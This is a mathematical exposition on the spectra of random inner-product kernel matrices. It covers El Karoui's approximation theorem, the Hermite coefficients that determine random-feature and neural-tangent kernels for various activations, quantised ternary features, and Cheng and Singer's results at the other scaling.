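With two distinct indices, the product is V_ij⁴, which involves the eighth power of an inner product. Its expectation may be infinite if the coordinates have only slightly more than four finite moments, so the proof relies on the truncation. The δ in the table is positive because the truncated coordinates are at most p^(1/2−δ). If the tails are heavy, δ can be close to zero and the two-index total may go to zero very slowly. For normal data, the total is only of order p^(−2).

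In the example, the three groups together give an expected trace(V⁴) of about 0.008. Its fourth root, 0.3, overstates the true norm of 0.09 but still tends to zero as p grows. By Markov's inequality, the norm therefore converges to zero in probability.

### How fast the squares vanish

*Just Interpolate* (2018) reworks the proof for finite samples and splits the error into diagonal, second-order and third-order parts. Its bounds on the diagonal and third-order parts fail with probability at most p^(−2), which is small enough for almost sure convergence. Its bound on the second-order part uses only Markov's inequality, which is why the theorem as a whole gives only convergence in probability.

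*Just Interpolate* gives a faster rate for the squares than this argument can prove. For light-tailed data, this rate approaches p^(−1/2), which would require a fourth moment of order p^(−2). But trace(V⁴) is always at least trace(V²)²/n, which is about 4/n in the example, and the three-index products alone contribute a term of order 1/p. So the fourth-moment method gives a rate no better than p^(−1/4).

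Kaushik and colleagues reach their rate of p^(−1/2) by a shorter argument. They replace the second point in each entry by an independent copy (decoupling), which can lower the expected norm by a factor of at most 8. Given the original points, the new matrix is a sum of independent random matrices, one for each copied point, and a matrix version of Khintchine's inequality bounds the norm of such a sum in terms of its variance. The variance depends on the average of V_ij·V_jk over X_j, which El Karoui also needs for the four-index products, but here one such average replaces the count of cases. Up to logarithms, the bound for V is of order √n/p + n/p^(3/2), so both terms are of order p^(−1/2) when n and p are proportional. But the argument requires normal data, or at least data with enough moments that match the normal ones.

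### The third-order term

The third-order part of each entry is E_ij·s_ij², where E_ij = f'''(ξ_ij)s_ij/6. The previous steps show that the matrix W with entries s_ij² has bounded operator norm, and the factors E_ij tend to zero uniformly because f''' is bounded near 0. El Karoui then bounds the third-order part using an inequality for entrywise products. If W is symmetric with no negative entries, and E is symmetric with all entries at most ζ in absolute value, then the matrix with entries E_ij·W_ij has operator norm at most ζ times that of W.

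The proof again expands a trace, here that of the 2k-th power of the product matrix, into a sum of products of 2k entries. Each term is at most ζ^(2k) times the corresponding term for W, so the trace is at most ζ^(2k)·trace(W^(2k)). Taking the 2k-th root and letting k tend to infinity gives the inequality.

The inequality can fail without the condition on the signs of W. For example, let W have independent random entries of +1 and −1, and let E = W. Every entry of their entrywise product is then 1, so for n = 1,000 the norm rises from about 63 to 1,000, even though ζ = 1. The proof therefore applies the inequality to the squares before centring them.

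### The diagonal and the origin of the identity term

The diagonal entries of the kernel matrix are f(s_ii), and s_ii is close to τ. The operator norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest absolute entry, so errors in the individual entries do not add up. If f has a continuous derivative near τ, we can therefore replace every diagonal entry by f(τ).

The approximation built from the off-diagonal entries, f(0)·11' + f'(0)·XX'/p, has diagonal entries f(0) + f'(0)s_ii, which are close to f(0) + f'(0)τ rather than f(τ). (The correction from the squares adds only a term of order 1/p.) Every diagonal entry is therefore off by nearly the same amount, υ = f(τ) − f(0) − f'(0)τ, and adding υI corrects the diagonal.

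If f is twice differentiable between 0 and τ, then

υ = ∫ (τ − t)f''(t) dt, with t running from 0 to τ.

So the curvature of f over the whole interval does affect the kernel matrix, but only through this one number.

A power series shows more clearly where the nonlinearity goes. A term b_k·t^k with k ≥ 2 contributes b_k·τ^k to each diagonal entry, but only about b_k·p^(−k/2) to an off-diagonal one. For e^t with τ = 1, the diagonal contributions from k = 2 onwards add up to 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + ... = e − 2, the shift found earlier. The kernel t² is an inner product of feature vectors whose entries are products of two coordinates. There are about p²/2 distinct products and only n points, so the centred feature vectors are nearly orthogonal, and their inner products are small except on the diagonal.

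The diagonal can be the largest source of error at finite size, even though it is the easiest part to control. In the example with f(t) = e^t, the diagonal error is about 0.3 for the point with the largest norm, while the centred squares contribute about 0.045 when multiplied by f''(0)/2.

Differences in length matter much more when they enter the off-diagonal entries. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) extends the Taylor argument to kernels that depend on the two lengths as well as the inner product. It drops every off-diagonal term that contains |X_i|²/p − τ and describes the result as consistent in operator norm. This fails for some smooth kernels of that form. For instance, if the entries are (|X_i|²/p)·(|X_j|²/p), replacing both lengths by their limits leaves an error whose eigenvalues are near ±45 in the example and grow like √n.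 El Karoui keeps the same kind of terms as those dropped here, through the vector ψ, in the theorem for distances.

### Why the histogram needs less smoothness

El Karoui uses the Stieltjes transform to show why an error with Frobenius norm small compared with √n does not affect the limiting histogram. If z has imaginary part v, changing an eigenvalue by Δ changes 1/(λ − z) by at most |Δ|/v². Averaging over the eigenvalues and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the transforms of M and K differ by at most

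‖M − K‖_F/(√n·v²),

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm.

The whole matrix of squares easily meets this requirement, since its Frobenius norm in the example is 1.7, while √n is about 32. It is therefore enough to bound the second derivative of f near 0 and the largest inner product, without separating the mean, computing a fourth moment or expanding f to third order. This is why Theorem 2.3 does not require independent coordinates. The Frobenius norm of the squares is at most n times the largest s_ij², so every |s_ij| only has to be somewhat smaller than p^(−1/4). This condition is much weaker than the p^(−1/2) of the example, which is why the concentration constant κ in the theorem may shrink almost as fast as 1/√p.

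For the histogram, f does not even need a second derivative. If f is differentiable at 0, the linear approximation to f(s_ij) has error at most ε|s_ij|, with ε tending to zero. The squares s_ij² add up to about n²/p in the isotropic case, so the squared Frobenius norm of the error is at most about ε²cn, which is small compared with n. This is consistent with the weaker condition that Do and Vu found.

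The linear approximation can match almost all the eigenvalues and still fail in operator norm. Take f(t) = |t|^(3/2), which has slope zero at 0 but no finite second derivative there. In the isotropic case, almost all the eigenvalues of its kernel matrix approach 1, as the approximation predicts. But the off-diagonal entries have a positive mean of order p^(−3/4), and because each row has about n of them, they produce an outlier that grows like p^(1/4). In the example, the outlier lies near 5.8.

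## How does the activation function determine the limiting kernel?

An infinitely wide random layer has a kernel of the form f(X_i'X_j/p), so El Karoui's theorem applies to neural networks too. In the limit, three numbers determine how the activation function affects the kernel: its squared mean, the square of its average slope, and its mean square minus the first two numbers.

### Three numbers for each activation

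Suppose first that every coordinate of the data is an independent +1 or −1, so that Σ = I and all points have squared length p. In terms of the Hermite coefficients a_k of the activation σ, the kernel f(t) = a_0² + a_1²t + a_2²t² + ... then has f(0) = a_0², f'(0) = a_1², f''(0) = 2a_2² and f(1) = E[σ(ξ)²] for a standard normal ξ. With these values, El Karoui's approximating matrix becomes

K = (a_0² + a_2²/p)·11' + a_1²·XX'/p + υI,

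υ = E[σ(ξ)²] − a_0² − a_1².

The coefficient a_1 = E[ξσ(ξ)] equals E[σ'(ξ)] by integration by parts, so it is the average slope of σ under the normal distribution. The identity weight υ equals a_2² + a_3² + ..., the mean squared error of the best straight-line fit to σ, so it is never negative. Independent noise of variance υ on each data point would add the same term υI, so in the limit, the nonlinear part of a neuron's output acts like noise. The coefficient a_2 also appears on its own, but only in a correction of order 1/p to the constant term.

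For example, the ReLU, max(x, 0), has mean 1/√(2π), mean slope 1/2 and mean square 1/2. This gives a_0² = 1/(2π), a_1² = 1/4 and υ = 1/4 − 1/(2π). The table lists these and other values, along with the bulk of the eigenvalues for n = p.

| σ(x) | Constant a_0² | Linear a_1² | Identity υ | a_2² | Bulk, n = p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| max(x, 0) | 0.159 | 0.25 | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.091 to 1.091 |
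| 1 if x > 0, else 0 | 0.25 | 0.159 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.091 to 0.727 |
| sign(x) | 0 | 0.637 | 0.363 | 0 | 0.363 to 2.910 |
| \|x\| | 0.637 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.318 | all near 0.363 |
| erf(x) | 0 | 0.424 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 to 1.738 |
| sin x | 0 | 0.368 | 0.064 | 0 | 0.064 to 1.536 |
| cos x | 0.368 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.184 | all near 0.200 |
| x³ | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 to 42 |

In *Random matrices in service of ML footprint*, Tiomoko Ali, Liao and Couillet (2021) give formulas for most of these coefficients for any variance of the neuron inputs. They describe the identity term as a form of regularisation, since adding υI to a kernel matrix resembles raising the ridge penalty.

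The cubic x³ is flat at zero, but its average slope is 3, which gives the linear weight of 9.

The ReLU row is a quarter of the sum of the rows for x and |x|, because max(x, 0) = (x + |x|)/2 and the odd and even parts of a function share no nonzero Hermite coefficients. The same split applies to the leaky rectifier, which has slope 1 for positive x and slope s for negative x. Its linear weight is (1 + s)²/4 and its identity weight is about 0.091·(1 − s)². With s = 0.1, a common choice, the weights are 0.303 and 0.074.

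For most activations the coefficients also depend on the scale of the neuron inputs. For erf, increasing the input variance from 1 to 10 raises the linear weight from 0.424 to 0.606 and the identity weight from 0.040 to 0.196, with the linear weight multiplying the Gram matrix of unit-variance data in both cases. Erf is nearly linear when the input scale is small and behaves like the sign function when the scale is very large.

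### The eigenvalues of a ReLU layer

With n = p = 1,000, the ReLU kernel matrix has one eigenvalue near 159.6 and 999 eigenvalues between about 0.091 and 1.091. The large eigenvalue is the sum of four contributions along the all-ones vector: 159.2 from a_0², 0.08 from a_2², 0.25 from the Gram matrix and 0.09 from the identity. As a check, the eigenvalues must sum to n·f(1) = 500. The large one is about a third of this total, and the others average 0.341, which equals a_1² + υ.

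If only the output weights train, the training error along the outlier's eigenvector shrinks about 1,750 times as fast as along the slowest direction. Gradient descent diverges if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so the outlier limits how fast the error can shrink in every other direction. Subtracting the constant 0.399 from the activation sets a_0 to zero and removes the outlier. The largest eigenvalue is then about 1.09, which is 12 times the smallest. The remaining constant term, a_2²/p in each entry, has an eigenvalue of 0.08, too small to create a new outlier.

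### Points of unequal length

The ReLU kernel depends on the lengths of the points as well as their inner product. Since max(λx, 0) = λ·max(x, 0) for positive λ, its entries are

r_i·r_j·f(cos θ_ij), with r_i = |X_i|/√p,

where θ_ij is the angle between the two points and f is the kernel for equal lengths. For normal data with Σ = I, every r_i is close to 1, and the linear and identity terms keep their form. But the constant term becomes a_0²·rr', where r is the vector of the r_i.

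In the example, r and the all-ones vector are only 1.3 degrees apart. But the constant term is so large that replacing r with the all-ones vector leaves an error with eigenvalues near ±3.6, and this error grows like √n. The theorem therefore fails in operator norm if one ignores the lengths. But the eigenvalues hardly move, because rr' and 11' both have rank one and their nonzero eigenvalues are almost equal.

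Centring the kernel matrix removes most of the difference. Tiomoko Ali and colleagues show that, for general activations, the remaining term is (a_2²/2)·ψψ', where ψ is the same vector of length differences as in El Karoui's theorem for distances. For normal data, the nonzero eigenvalue of this term is about a_2²c, which is 0.08 for ReLU when n = p.

The sign function has the kernel (2/π)·arcsin(t), whose slope is infinite at t = 1, like that of the kernel for neurons that output 0 or 1. Do and Vu's theorem again covers the eigenvalue histogram, but here the operator-norm result also holds. El Karoui needs the derivative near τ only for the diagonal entries, and these are all exactly 1 because a sign neuron's output does not depend on the length of its input. Off the diagonal, the kernel is smooth, its second-order term is zero, and the higher powers are negligible. Replacing each cosine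 by X_i'X_j/p only multiplies the rows and columns of the Gram matrix by factors close to 1, so the change is small in operator norm.

### Activations with no linear part

If a_1 = 0, the Gram matrix does not appear in K. This happens for every even activation, such as |x| and cos x, and for some odd ones, such as x³ − 3x. If the points also have equal length, the centred kernel matrix contains no information about the directions in which the data vary, as with the kernel t² in kernel PCA. This remains true when Σ is not the identity, as long as the data satisfy El Karoui's assumptions and a_1 = 0 at the scale of the neuron inputs.

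The term in ψ remains for normal data. With σ(x) = |x| and n = p, almost all eigenvalues of the centred matrix lie near 0.363, and one lies near 0.68, with an eigenvector close to ψ. The layer can distinguish points only by their length. This is why such activations can separate classes by their covariances but not by their means.

Fan and Wang reach the corresponding conclusion for networks whose widths grow in proportion to n. When a smooth, centred and normalised activation has average slope zero, the limiting eigenvalue histogram of the conjugate kernel at every layer does not depend on the spectrum of the input data.

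### Training all the weights

The neural tangent kernel adds a term from the gradients of the first-layer weights. Here both layers train, and the first-layer weights are w_j = v_j/√p, where the entries of v_j and the output weights are all standard normal. The gradients of the output weights again give f(t). The gradient for v_j is proportional to σ'(w_j·x)·x/√p, so the inner product of these gradients at two points tends to t·E[σ'(U)σ'(V)], where U and V have correlation t.

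Differentiating a Hermite polynomial gives a multiple of the previous one, h_k' = √k·h_(k−1). The expectation E[σ'(U)σ'(V)] is therefore the derivative of f, and the tangent kernel for a network with one hidden layer is

f(t) + t·f'(t) = a_0² + 2a_1²t + 3a_2²t² + ...

Training the first layer thus multiplies the k-th coefficient by k + 1, so the constant weight stays at a_0² and the linear weight doubles. The identity weight is the kernel's value at t = 1, E[σ(ξ)²] + E[σ'(ξ)²], minus the constant and linear weights. For ReLU, the constant, linear and identity weights are 0.159, 0.5 and 0.341.

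With n = p = 1,000, the tangent kernel of the ReLU network has a bulk from 0.341 to 2.341 and an outlier near 160.2. Its smallest eigenvalue is almost four times that of the conjugate kernel, and the ratio of the bulk's upper edge to its lower edge is 7 instead of 12. In the limit, training both layers therefore speeds up the fit in every direction, and the slowest directions speed up the most proportionally.

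Like the sign kernel, the ReLU tangent kernel has infinite slope at t = 1. This is harmless here too, because the tangent kernel's diagonal entries are exactly |X_i|²/p.

The formula fails for the sign function itself because the series for the tangent kernel diverges at t = 1, which makes the identity weight infinite. In practice, the derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at the jump, so ordinary gradient descent cannot move the first-layer weights.

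### Depth

Deep networks are easiest to analyse when the activation is centred and normalised, with E[σ(ξ)] = 0 and E[σ(ξ)²] = 1. If two points have correlation t at the input of the first layer, their feature vectors after that layer have correlation f(t), and they keep unit length because f(1) = 1. The inputs to a neuron in the next layer are again jointly normal, with variance 1 and correlation f(t), so the second layer has the kernel f(f(t)). After L layers, the kernel is f applied L times to t.

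Since f(0) = 0, every application of f starts from 0 again. By the chain rule, the slope of the L-layer kernel at 0 is the product of L factors f'(0) = b², where b = E[σ'(ξ)]. The three weights are therefore 0, b^(2L) and 1 − b^(2L). One layer sends each eigenvalue λ of the Gram matrix to 1 − b² + b²λ, and L layers repeat this map L times. (Layers of finite width also add random-matrix noise.)

The squares of the Hermite coefficients add up to 1 here, so b² is below 1 for every activation except x and −x. For all other activations, the linear weight decays geometrically with depth, at a rate that varies a lot between them. The table gives b^(2L) for the sign function, for ReLU after centring and rescaling, and for erf after rescaling.

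| Layers L | sign | ReLU, centred | erf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.733 | 0.914 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.538 | 0.835 |
| 3 | 0.258 | 0.395 | 0.763 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.212 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.045 | 0.405 |

Five erf layers reduce the linear part about as much as one sign layer. With n = p, the bulk of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues after ten layers runs from 0.989 to 1.033 for sign and from 0.595 to 2.215 for erf. The sign network's kernel matrix is therefore almost the identity, and the representations of any two distinct points are nearly orthogonal at the last layer.

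The decay holds in the limit where L stays fixed while n and p grow. The weight lost from the Gram matrix goes to the identity, so the decay does not mean that the later layers add useful nonlinear features.

An activation with a nonzero mean behaves differently. If ReLU is rescaled by √2 but not centred, the three weights are 0.318, 0.5 and 0.182 after one layer, and 0.605, 0.200 and 0.195 after three. The linear part shrinks again, but most of the lost weight moves to the constant term, so all points deep in such a network look alike rather than orthogonal.

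The tangent kernel of a deep network has a similar formula. *"Lossless" Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2024) derives recursions for all its coefficients. In the centred and normalised case, the recursion for the linear weight gives (L + 1)·b^(2L). Fan and Wang's analysis explains the factor L + 1. They approximate the tangent kernel, up to a multiple of the identity, by a weighted sum of the Gram matrix of the inputs and the conjugate kernels of all L layers. The conjugate kernel of layer l has linear weight b^(2l) and enters the sum with weight b^(2(L−l)), so each of the L + 1 terms contributes b^(2L).

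The diagonal of the tangent kernel grows at the same time. If d_L is its limiting value after L layers, then

d_L = 1 + E[σ'(ξ)²]·d_(L−1), with d_0 = 1.

This recursion comes from the proof by Gu and colleagues, whose theorem statement omits the factor d_(L−1). For the rescaled erf, E[σ'(ξ)²] is about 1.23, so after ten layers the diagonal is about 37.1 and the linear weight is 4.46. The linear part makes up 12 percent of the diagonal, compared with 41 percent for the conjugate kernel, because the growth of the identity term outweighs the extra factor L + 1.

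### Interchangeable activations

Two activations with the same a_0², a_1², a_2² and mean square have the same limiting kernel matrix, however different their graphs. One can check that the polynomial

0.199 + 0.370x + 0.199x² + 0.043x³

agrees with ReLU in all four numbers, up to rounding. On data that meet the assumptions, an infinitely wide layer of these cubic neurons would eventually be indistinguishable from a layer of rectifiers.

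The distribution of the weights also matters little. Tiomoko Ali and colleagues assume only that the weights are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero, variance one (before scaling) and a finite fourth moment. If a data point's length is spread over many coordinates, the input to a neuron is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is close to normal by the central limit theorem. If the point has only a few large coordinates, the distribution of the weights still matters.

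Their result concerns the centred kernel matrix, and centring is necessary. For example, if σ(x) = x², the data have coordinates ±1, and the weights have fourth moment μ before scaling, then the kernel entry for two points is exactly 1 + 2t² + (μ − 3)/p. The last term vanishes for normal weights, where μ = 3. For other weights, it adds a matrix with all entries equal, whose eigenvalue (μ − 3)c does not vanish as n and p grow. Centring removes this matrix.

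This freedom makes it possible to replace a layer with one that needs fewer computing resources. The ternary random features of Tiomoko Ali and colleagues use only three values for the weights and three for the activation. Each weight is 0 with probability ε and otherwise takes one of two opposite values with equal probability, scaled to keep the variance at one. The activation is −1 below a threshold s_1, +1 above a larger threshold s_2, and 0 in between. The thresholds are chosen so that a_1² and a_2² match those of the original activation. Centring removes the constant term, and changing the ridge penalty can compensate for any difference in υ.

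For neuron inputs of variance one, with φ the standard normal density, the matching conditions are

a_1 = φ(s_1) + φ(s_2) and √2·a_2 = s_1φ(s_1) + s_2φ(s_2).

The threshold equations printed in the paper have different constants and contradict its table. For the sign function, they give a linear weight of 0.405 instead of 0.637. A ternary neuron needs thresholds of about 0.54 and 1.38 to imitate ReLU. It then outputs −1 for 70 percent of its inputs, 0 for 21 percent and +1 for 8 percent. Its identity weight is 0.155, compared with 0.091 for ReLU, so ridge regression with the ternary features should use a penalty smaller by 0.064 to give the same predictions as with ReLU features.

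Computing the ternary features takes no multiplications, and with ε = 0.9 it takes a tenth of the additions. Tiomoko Ali and colleagues compared them with random Fourier features, which approximate the Gaussian kernel using the cosines and sines of random projections. In ridge regression on images of the digits 7 and 9, with n = 1,024, p = 512 and 50,000 features, they found virtually no loss of accuracy even with 90 percent of the weights at zero. The identity weights were 0.44 and 0.39, so the penalty hardly needed adjusting. The gap between the two methods was larger with fewer features, as expected, because the theorem is about infinite width.

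In logistic regression on a forest-cover dataset, ternary features were about as accurate as low-precision random Fourier features that used 8 times as much memory and Nyström approximations that used 16 or 32 times as much. These ratios count one bit per ternary feature, but a simple code for three values takes about 1.6 bits, which would reduce the ratio of 32 to about 20. The theorem cannot fully explain this result, because the dataset has 418,000 training points in 54 dimensions, which is far from the proportional regime.

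Gu and colleagues extend the idea to deep, fully connected networks. They choose a quantised activation for each layer in turn, so that the coefficients of the linear term and the two second-order terms match those of the original. Every hidden layer except the last uses an activation with two output values, 0 and a constant, which leaves three parameters for three equations. The last hidden layer uses three output values, and the extra parameters allow its diagonal to match too. The weights are ternary, as before.

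They tested the scheme on networks with three hidden ReLU layers and a trainable classification layer, using MNIST digits and features that a pretrained convolutional network had extracted from CIFAR-10. They also varied the layer widths. With up to 90 percent of the weights set to zero, they report a small loss of accuracy and up to 1,000 times less memory. At equal memory, their networks were more accurate than networks pruned of their smallest weights. A variant that quantised only the weights lost almost no accuracy, so most of the remaining loss seems to come from quantising the activations. A weight that is zero nine times out of ten carries about 0.57 bits, so ternary weights alone would save a factor of about 56 over 32-bit numbers, not 1,000.

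"Lossless" in the title refers to the limiting kernel. The method draws the ternary weights at random without using the values of the original weights, so it replaces one untrained network with another and cannot preserve what a network has learned. Even at initialisation, the match is not quite complete. The theorem requires activations with mean zero but does not centre the kernel matrix, so a constant term like the one for x² can remain when the first-layer weights are not normal. The approximation had a small operator-norm error of 0.15 on synthetic data with n = 8,000 and p = 2,000, but an error of 6.86 on a pair of MNIST digits. The 2024 version corrects an algebraic mistake in the tangent-kernel coefficients of the 2022 NeurIPS version, so implementations should use the later formulas.

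## What happens when the nonlinearity acts on values of order one?

El Karoui's theorem discards almost all of f because f acts on numbers that shrink as p grows. Cheng and Singer remove this effect by changing the scaling. They divide each inner product by √p instead of p, which gives

x_ij = X_i'X_j/√p.

For independent standard normal coordinates, x_ij has variance one and is close to standard normal. The matrix has entries k(x_ij)/√p off the diagonal and zeros on it, where k is a fixed function. The whole shape of k now matters, and k may be discontinuous. Part of the motivation for studying this matrix was a kernel for tomographic images, which compares two images after rotating them into their best alignment. A small change in the images can abruptly change the best angle, which makes the kernel discontinuous.

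Any f(t) fits this form with k(x) = √p·f(x/√p), apart from the diagonal. The two scalings therefore differ in how steep the kernel is. With p = 1,000, tanh t is nearly linear over the range of the inner products, but tanh(√p·t) bends within that range, so El Karoui's approximation does not describe it.

### The theorem of Cheng and Singer

Let ξ be standard normal and suppose that E[k(ξ)] = 0. Define

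a = E[ξk(ξ)] and ν = E[k(ξ)²].

Here a is the first Hermite coefficient of the kernel function itself, not of an activation. As n and p grow with n/p tending to c, the eigenvalue histogram converges to a limit whose Stieltjes transform m solves

−1/m = z + a(1 − 1/(1 + acm)) + c(ν − a²)m.

A nonzero mean a_0 only adds an outlier near a_0·c·√p.

Any bounded k with mean zero satisfies the conditions, as do some functions that diverge at zero. Cheng and Singer simulated |x|^(−1/4) minus its mean with n = 4,000 and p = 2,000. The matrix entries have no finite fourth moment, yet the eigenvalue histogram was close to the predicted semicircle, which ends at about ±1.31.

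The diagonal is set to zero because it could otherwise push the whole spectrum off to infinity, as Dubova, Lu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Universality for the global spectrum of random inner-product kernel matrices*. For k(x) = x³ and n = p = 1,000, the original diagonal entries would be near 1,000. With normal data, they would vary from point to point with a standard deviation of about 134, while the bulk of the zero-diagonal matrix is about 16 wide.

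### Removing one row

As for the Gram matrix, the proof sets aside one data point, X_n, but the column for that point now has a linear and a nonlinear part. Let η_i be the component of X_i in the direction of X_n. The η_i are independent standard normals, and since |X_n| is close to √p, the entries of the last column are close to k(η_i)/√p. Write k(x) = ax + r(x), where r(ξ) is uncorrelated with ξ and has variance ν − a².

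The inner products among the other points also depend slightly on the η_i. Each x_ij is the inner product of the parts orthogonal to X_n, divided by √p, plus η_iη_j/√p. A first-order expansion therefore adds k'·η_iη_j/p to each entry. The average slope of k is a, so the matrix of the other n − 1 points is close to

Ã + (a/p)ηη',

where Ã is independent of η and has nearly the same transform m as the full matrix. The slopes fluctuate around a, and Cheng and Singer bound the effect with a fourth-moment count like El Karoui's.

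The last diagonal entry of the inverse is 1/(−z − q), where q is the quadratic form of the last column in the inverse for the other points. It splits into three parts:

- The nonlinear part of the column contributes c(ν − a²)m, because its entries behave like independent noise of variance (ν − a²)/p.
- The cross terms between the linear and nonlinear parts average out.
- The linear part would contribute a²cm on its own, but the term (a/p)ηη' points in the same direction and divides this by 1 + acm. The result equals a(1 − 1/(1 + acm)).

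Adding these up and replacing the diagonal entry by its average m gives the theorem. Without the division by 1 + acm, the linear part would also act like noise, and the limit would be a semicircle for every kernel.

A discontinuous k has no slope at its jumps, so the first step is to replace k with a polynomial. If the mean squared difference between the two functions is ε, the Stieltjes transform at a fixed z changes by at most a constant multiple of √ε.

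### Recovering El Karoui's bulk

When ν = a², the last term disappears and the equation becomes the Marchenko-Pastur equation for the Gram matrix with its diagonal removed, multiplied by a. This happens for a fixed smooth f because, after subtracting the mean, k(x) = √p·f(x/√p) approaches f'(0)x, so a tends to f'(0) and ν to f'(0)². The bulk of the zero-diagonal matrix is then the Marchenko-Pastur law, shifted left by 1 and multiplied by f'(0). Restoring the diagonal and the constant f(0) shifts the bulk by f(1) − f(0), so the total shift is f(1) − f(0) − f'(0), which is El Karoui's υ for τ = 1.

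At finite p, ν is still slightly larger than a². For f(t) = e^t and n = p = 1,000, the difference accounts for the small semicircle that came from the centred squares in El Karoui's proof. As p grows, this semicircle shrinks to a point in his scaling but keeps its width in Cheng and Singer's.

### A linear map plus noise

Cheng and Singer noticed that the limit is a semicircle when a = 0. Fan and Montanari, in *The Spectral Norm of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices*, identified the limit for every a as the free additive convolution of a Marchenko-Pastur law and a semicircle law.

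Ordinary convolution gives the distribution of the sum of two independent random numbers. Free additive convolution gives the limiting eigenvalue histogram of A + B when A and B are large symmetric matrices whose eigenvectors are unrelated, for example after a uniformly random rotation of one of them. Suppose W is a noise matrix whose semicircle ends at ±2. The bulk of W + W runs from −4 to 4, because the eigenvectors coincide and each eigenvalue doubles. If we add an independent copy of W instead, the bulk ends at about ±2.83.

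To compute a free convolution, solve the equation for m to get z as a function of m, and form z + 1/m. Written as a function of −m, this is called the R-transform, and R-transforms add under free convolution. Cheng and Singer's equation gives

z + 1/m = −a(1 − 1/(1 + acm)) − c(ν − a²)m.

The first term on the right belongs to a(XX'/p − I), and the second to a semicircle with variance c(ν − a²). The kernel matrix therefore has the same limiting histogram as

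a(XX'/p − I) + √(c(ν − a²))·W,

where W is independent of the data. Lu and Yau (2022), in *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices*, describe the nonlinear kernel as equivalent to "a linear and noisy transformation".

They also explain heuristically where the noise comes from. If the points lie on a sphere, the degree-d part of k is an inner product between feature vectors with about p^d/d! coordinates. Its kernel matrix is thus a Gram matrix of n points in that many dimensions, with the diagonal removed. For d = 1 this is the usual Gram matrix. For d = 2 and n = p = 1,000, there are about 500,000 dimensions, so the ratio of points to dimensions is 0.002. A Marchenko-Pastur law with such a small ratio is almost a semicircle once centred and rescaled. Here it runs from −1.96 to 2.04, while the semicircle runs from −2 to 2. The higher-degree parts are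 even closer to semicircles. The parts behave as if they were independent, so their sum also has a semicircle law, with variance equal to the sum of their variances.

The data fully determine the kernel matrix, so the "noise" W is not a component of it that could be averaged away by recomputing the matrix. The equivalence concerns the eigenvalues, whereas El Karoui's approximation is close to the kernel matrix itself. In the new scaling, subtracting the linear part a(XX'/p − I) from a kernel matrix leaves a matrix whose norm tends to zero only if ν = a².

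Apart from an overall scale, the limit depends on k only through the sign of a and the ratio a²/ν, which is the share of k's variance that comes from its linear part. The table uses c = 1 and rescales each kernel so that ν = 1. The soft threshold sets values between −2 and 2 to zero and moves all others 2 units towards zero.

| k(x), before rescaling | Linear share a²/ν | Bulk |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | −1 to 3 |
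| tanh x | 93% | −1.25 to 2.93 |
| sign(x) | 64% | −1.64 to 2.62 |
| x³ | 60% | −1.68 to 2.58 |
| soft threshold at 2 | 18% | −1.94 to 2.11 |
| \|x\| − 0.80 | 0% | −2 to 2 |

The cubic looks very different here than in El Karoui's scaling, where the kernel matrix for t³ tends to the identity. Off the diagonal, that matrix is the matrix for x³ divided by p, so their off-diagonal parts are both 60 percent linear. But in his scaling, the linear part is negligible next to the diagonal.

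### The sign kernel

The sign kernel, k(x) = 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, applies the sign function directly to the inner product of two data points. A layer of sign neurons instead has the kernel (2/π)·arcsin(t), which is smooth at zero. The sign kernel has parameters a = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 and ν = 1, so a² ≈ 0.637 and the remainder ν − a² ≈ 0.363. The last two values are also the linear and identity weights, respectively, for the sign layer. The layer's kernel averages over infinitely many neurons, which puts its nonlinear part on the diagonal. The sign kernel has no such average, and its nonlinear part is spread over all the entries.

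For c = 1, clearing the fractions in the theorem gives the cubic equation

0.290m³ + (1 + 0.798z)m² + (0.798 + z)m + 1 = 0.

At z = 0 the roots are −2.91 and −0.27 ± 1.05i, so the density there is 1.05/π, or about 0.336. The complex pair exists for z between −1.64 and 2.62, which are the edges of the bulk. The linear part alone would have a bulk from −0.80 to 2.39, and the noise alone would have one from −1.21 to 1.21.

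Cheng and Singer picture the points as people, with an entry of +1 for a pair of friends and −1 otherwise. Two people with a common friend are slightly more likely to be friends, with a probability of about 50.8 percent instead of 50 when p = 1,000. This small excess makes the histogram visibly lopsided because each pair has so many possible common friends.

The matrix with entries 1 for friends and 0 otherwise is the adjacency matrix of a random geometric graph, as *Local and global expansion in random geometric graphs* (2022) points out. With n = p = 1,000, its largest eigenvalue is near 500, and the others lie between about −26 and 41. If coin flips decided the friendships, the others would lie between about −32 and 32.

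With more points per dimension, the eigenvalues that carry the geometry separate from the noise. Cheng and Singer also simulated the sign kernel with n = 4,000 and p = 400, so c = 10. At this ratio, the equation gives a bulk in two pieces. Ninety percent of the eigenvalues lie between −4.45 and 2.75, and the remaining 400, one for each dimension, lie between 3.61 and 13.37. This split corresponds to an older result for fixed p, in which the top p eigenvectors of the sign kernel recover the positions of the points up to rotation and scale. At c = 1 there is no gap, so the histogram does not show which eigenvalues carry the geometry.

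### Data that are not normal

The proof uses the rotational symmetry of normal data, and Cheng and Singer extended it to points drawn uniformly from a sphere. In their simulations, the limit appeared to be the same for coordinates of +1 and −1, but they left the general question open. Do and Vu answered it for independent, identically distributed coordinates with bounded moments of every order, by comparing the matrix with the one for normal data. If k is a polynomial, only a finite number of moments need to be bounded, and that number depends on the degree.

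The conditions on k have to hold for the actual distribution of x_ij, which is only approximately normal at finite p. Polynomials can approximate any k with finite variance when the coordinates are bounded, but the approximation can fail for coordinates with heavier tails, so one has to check it in that case.

Dubova and colleagues prove that the histogram also stays the same if k acts on √p times the cosine of the angle between the two points. This version ignores differences in length, which affect the largest eigenvalues.

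### The largest eigenvalue

Cheng and Singer's theorem does not determine the largest eigenvalue. For each Hermite polynomial of degree one or more, they proved only that the expected operator norm is at most a multiple of n^(1/4), although it appeared to be bounded by a constant in their simulations.

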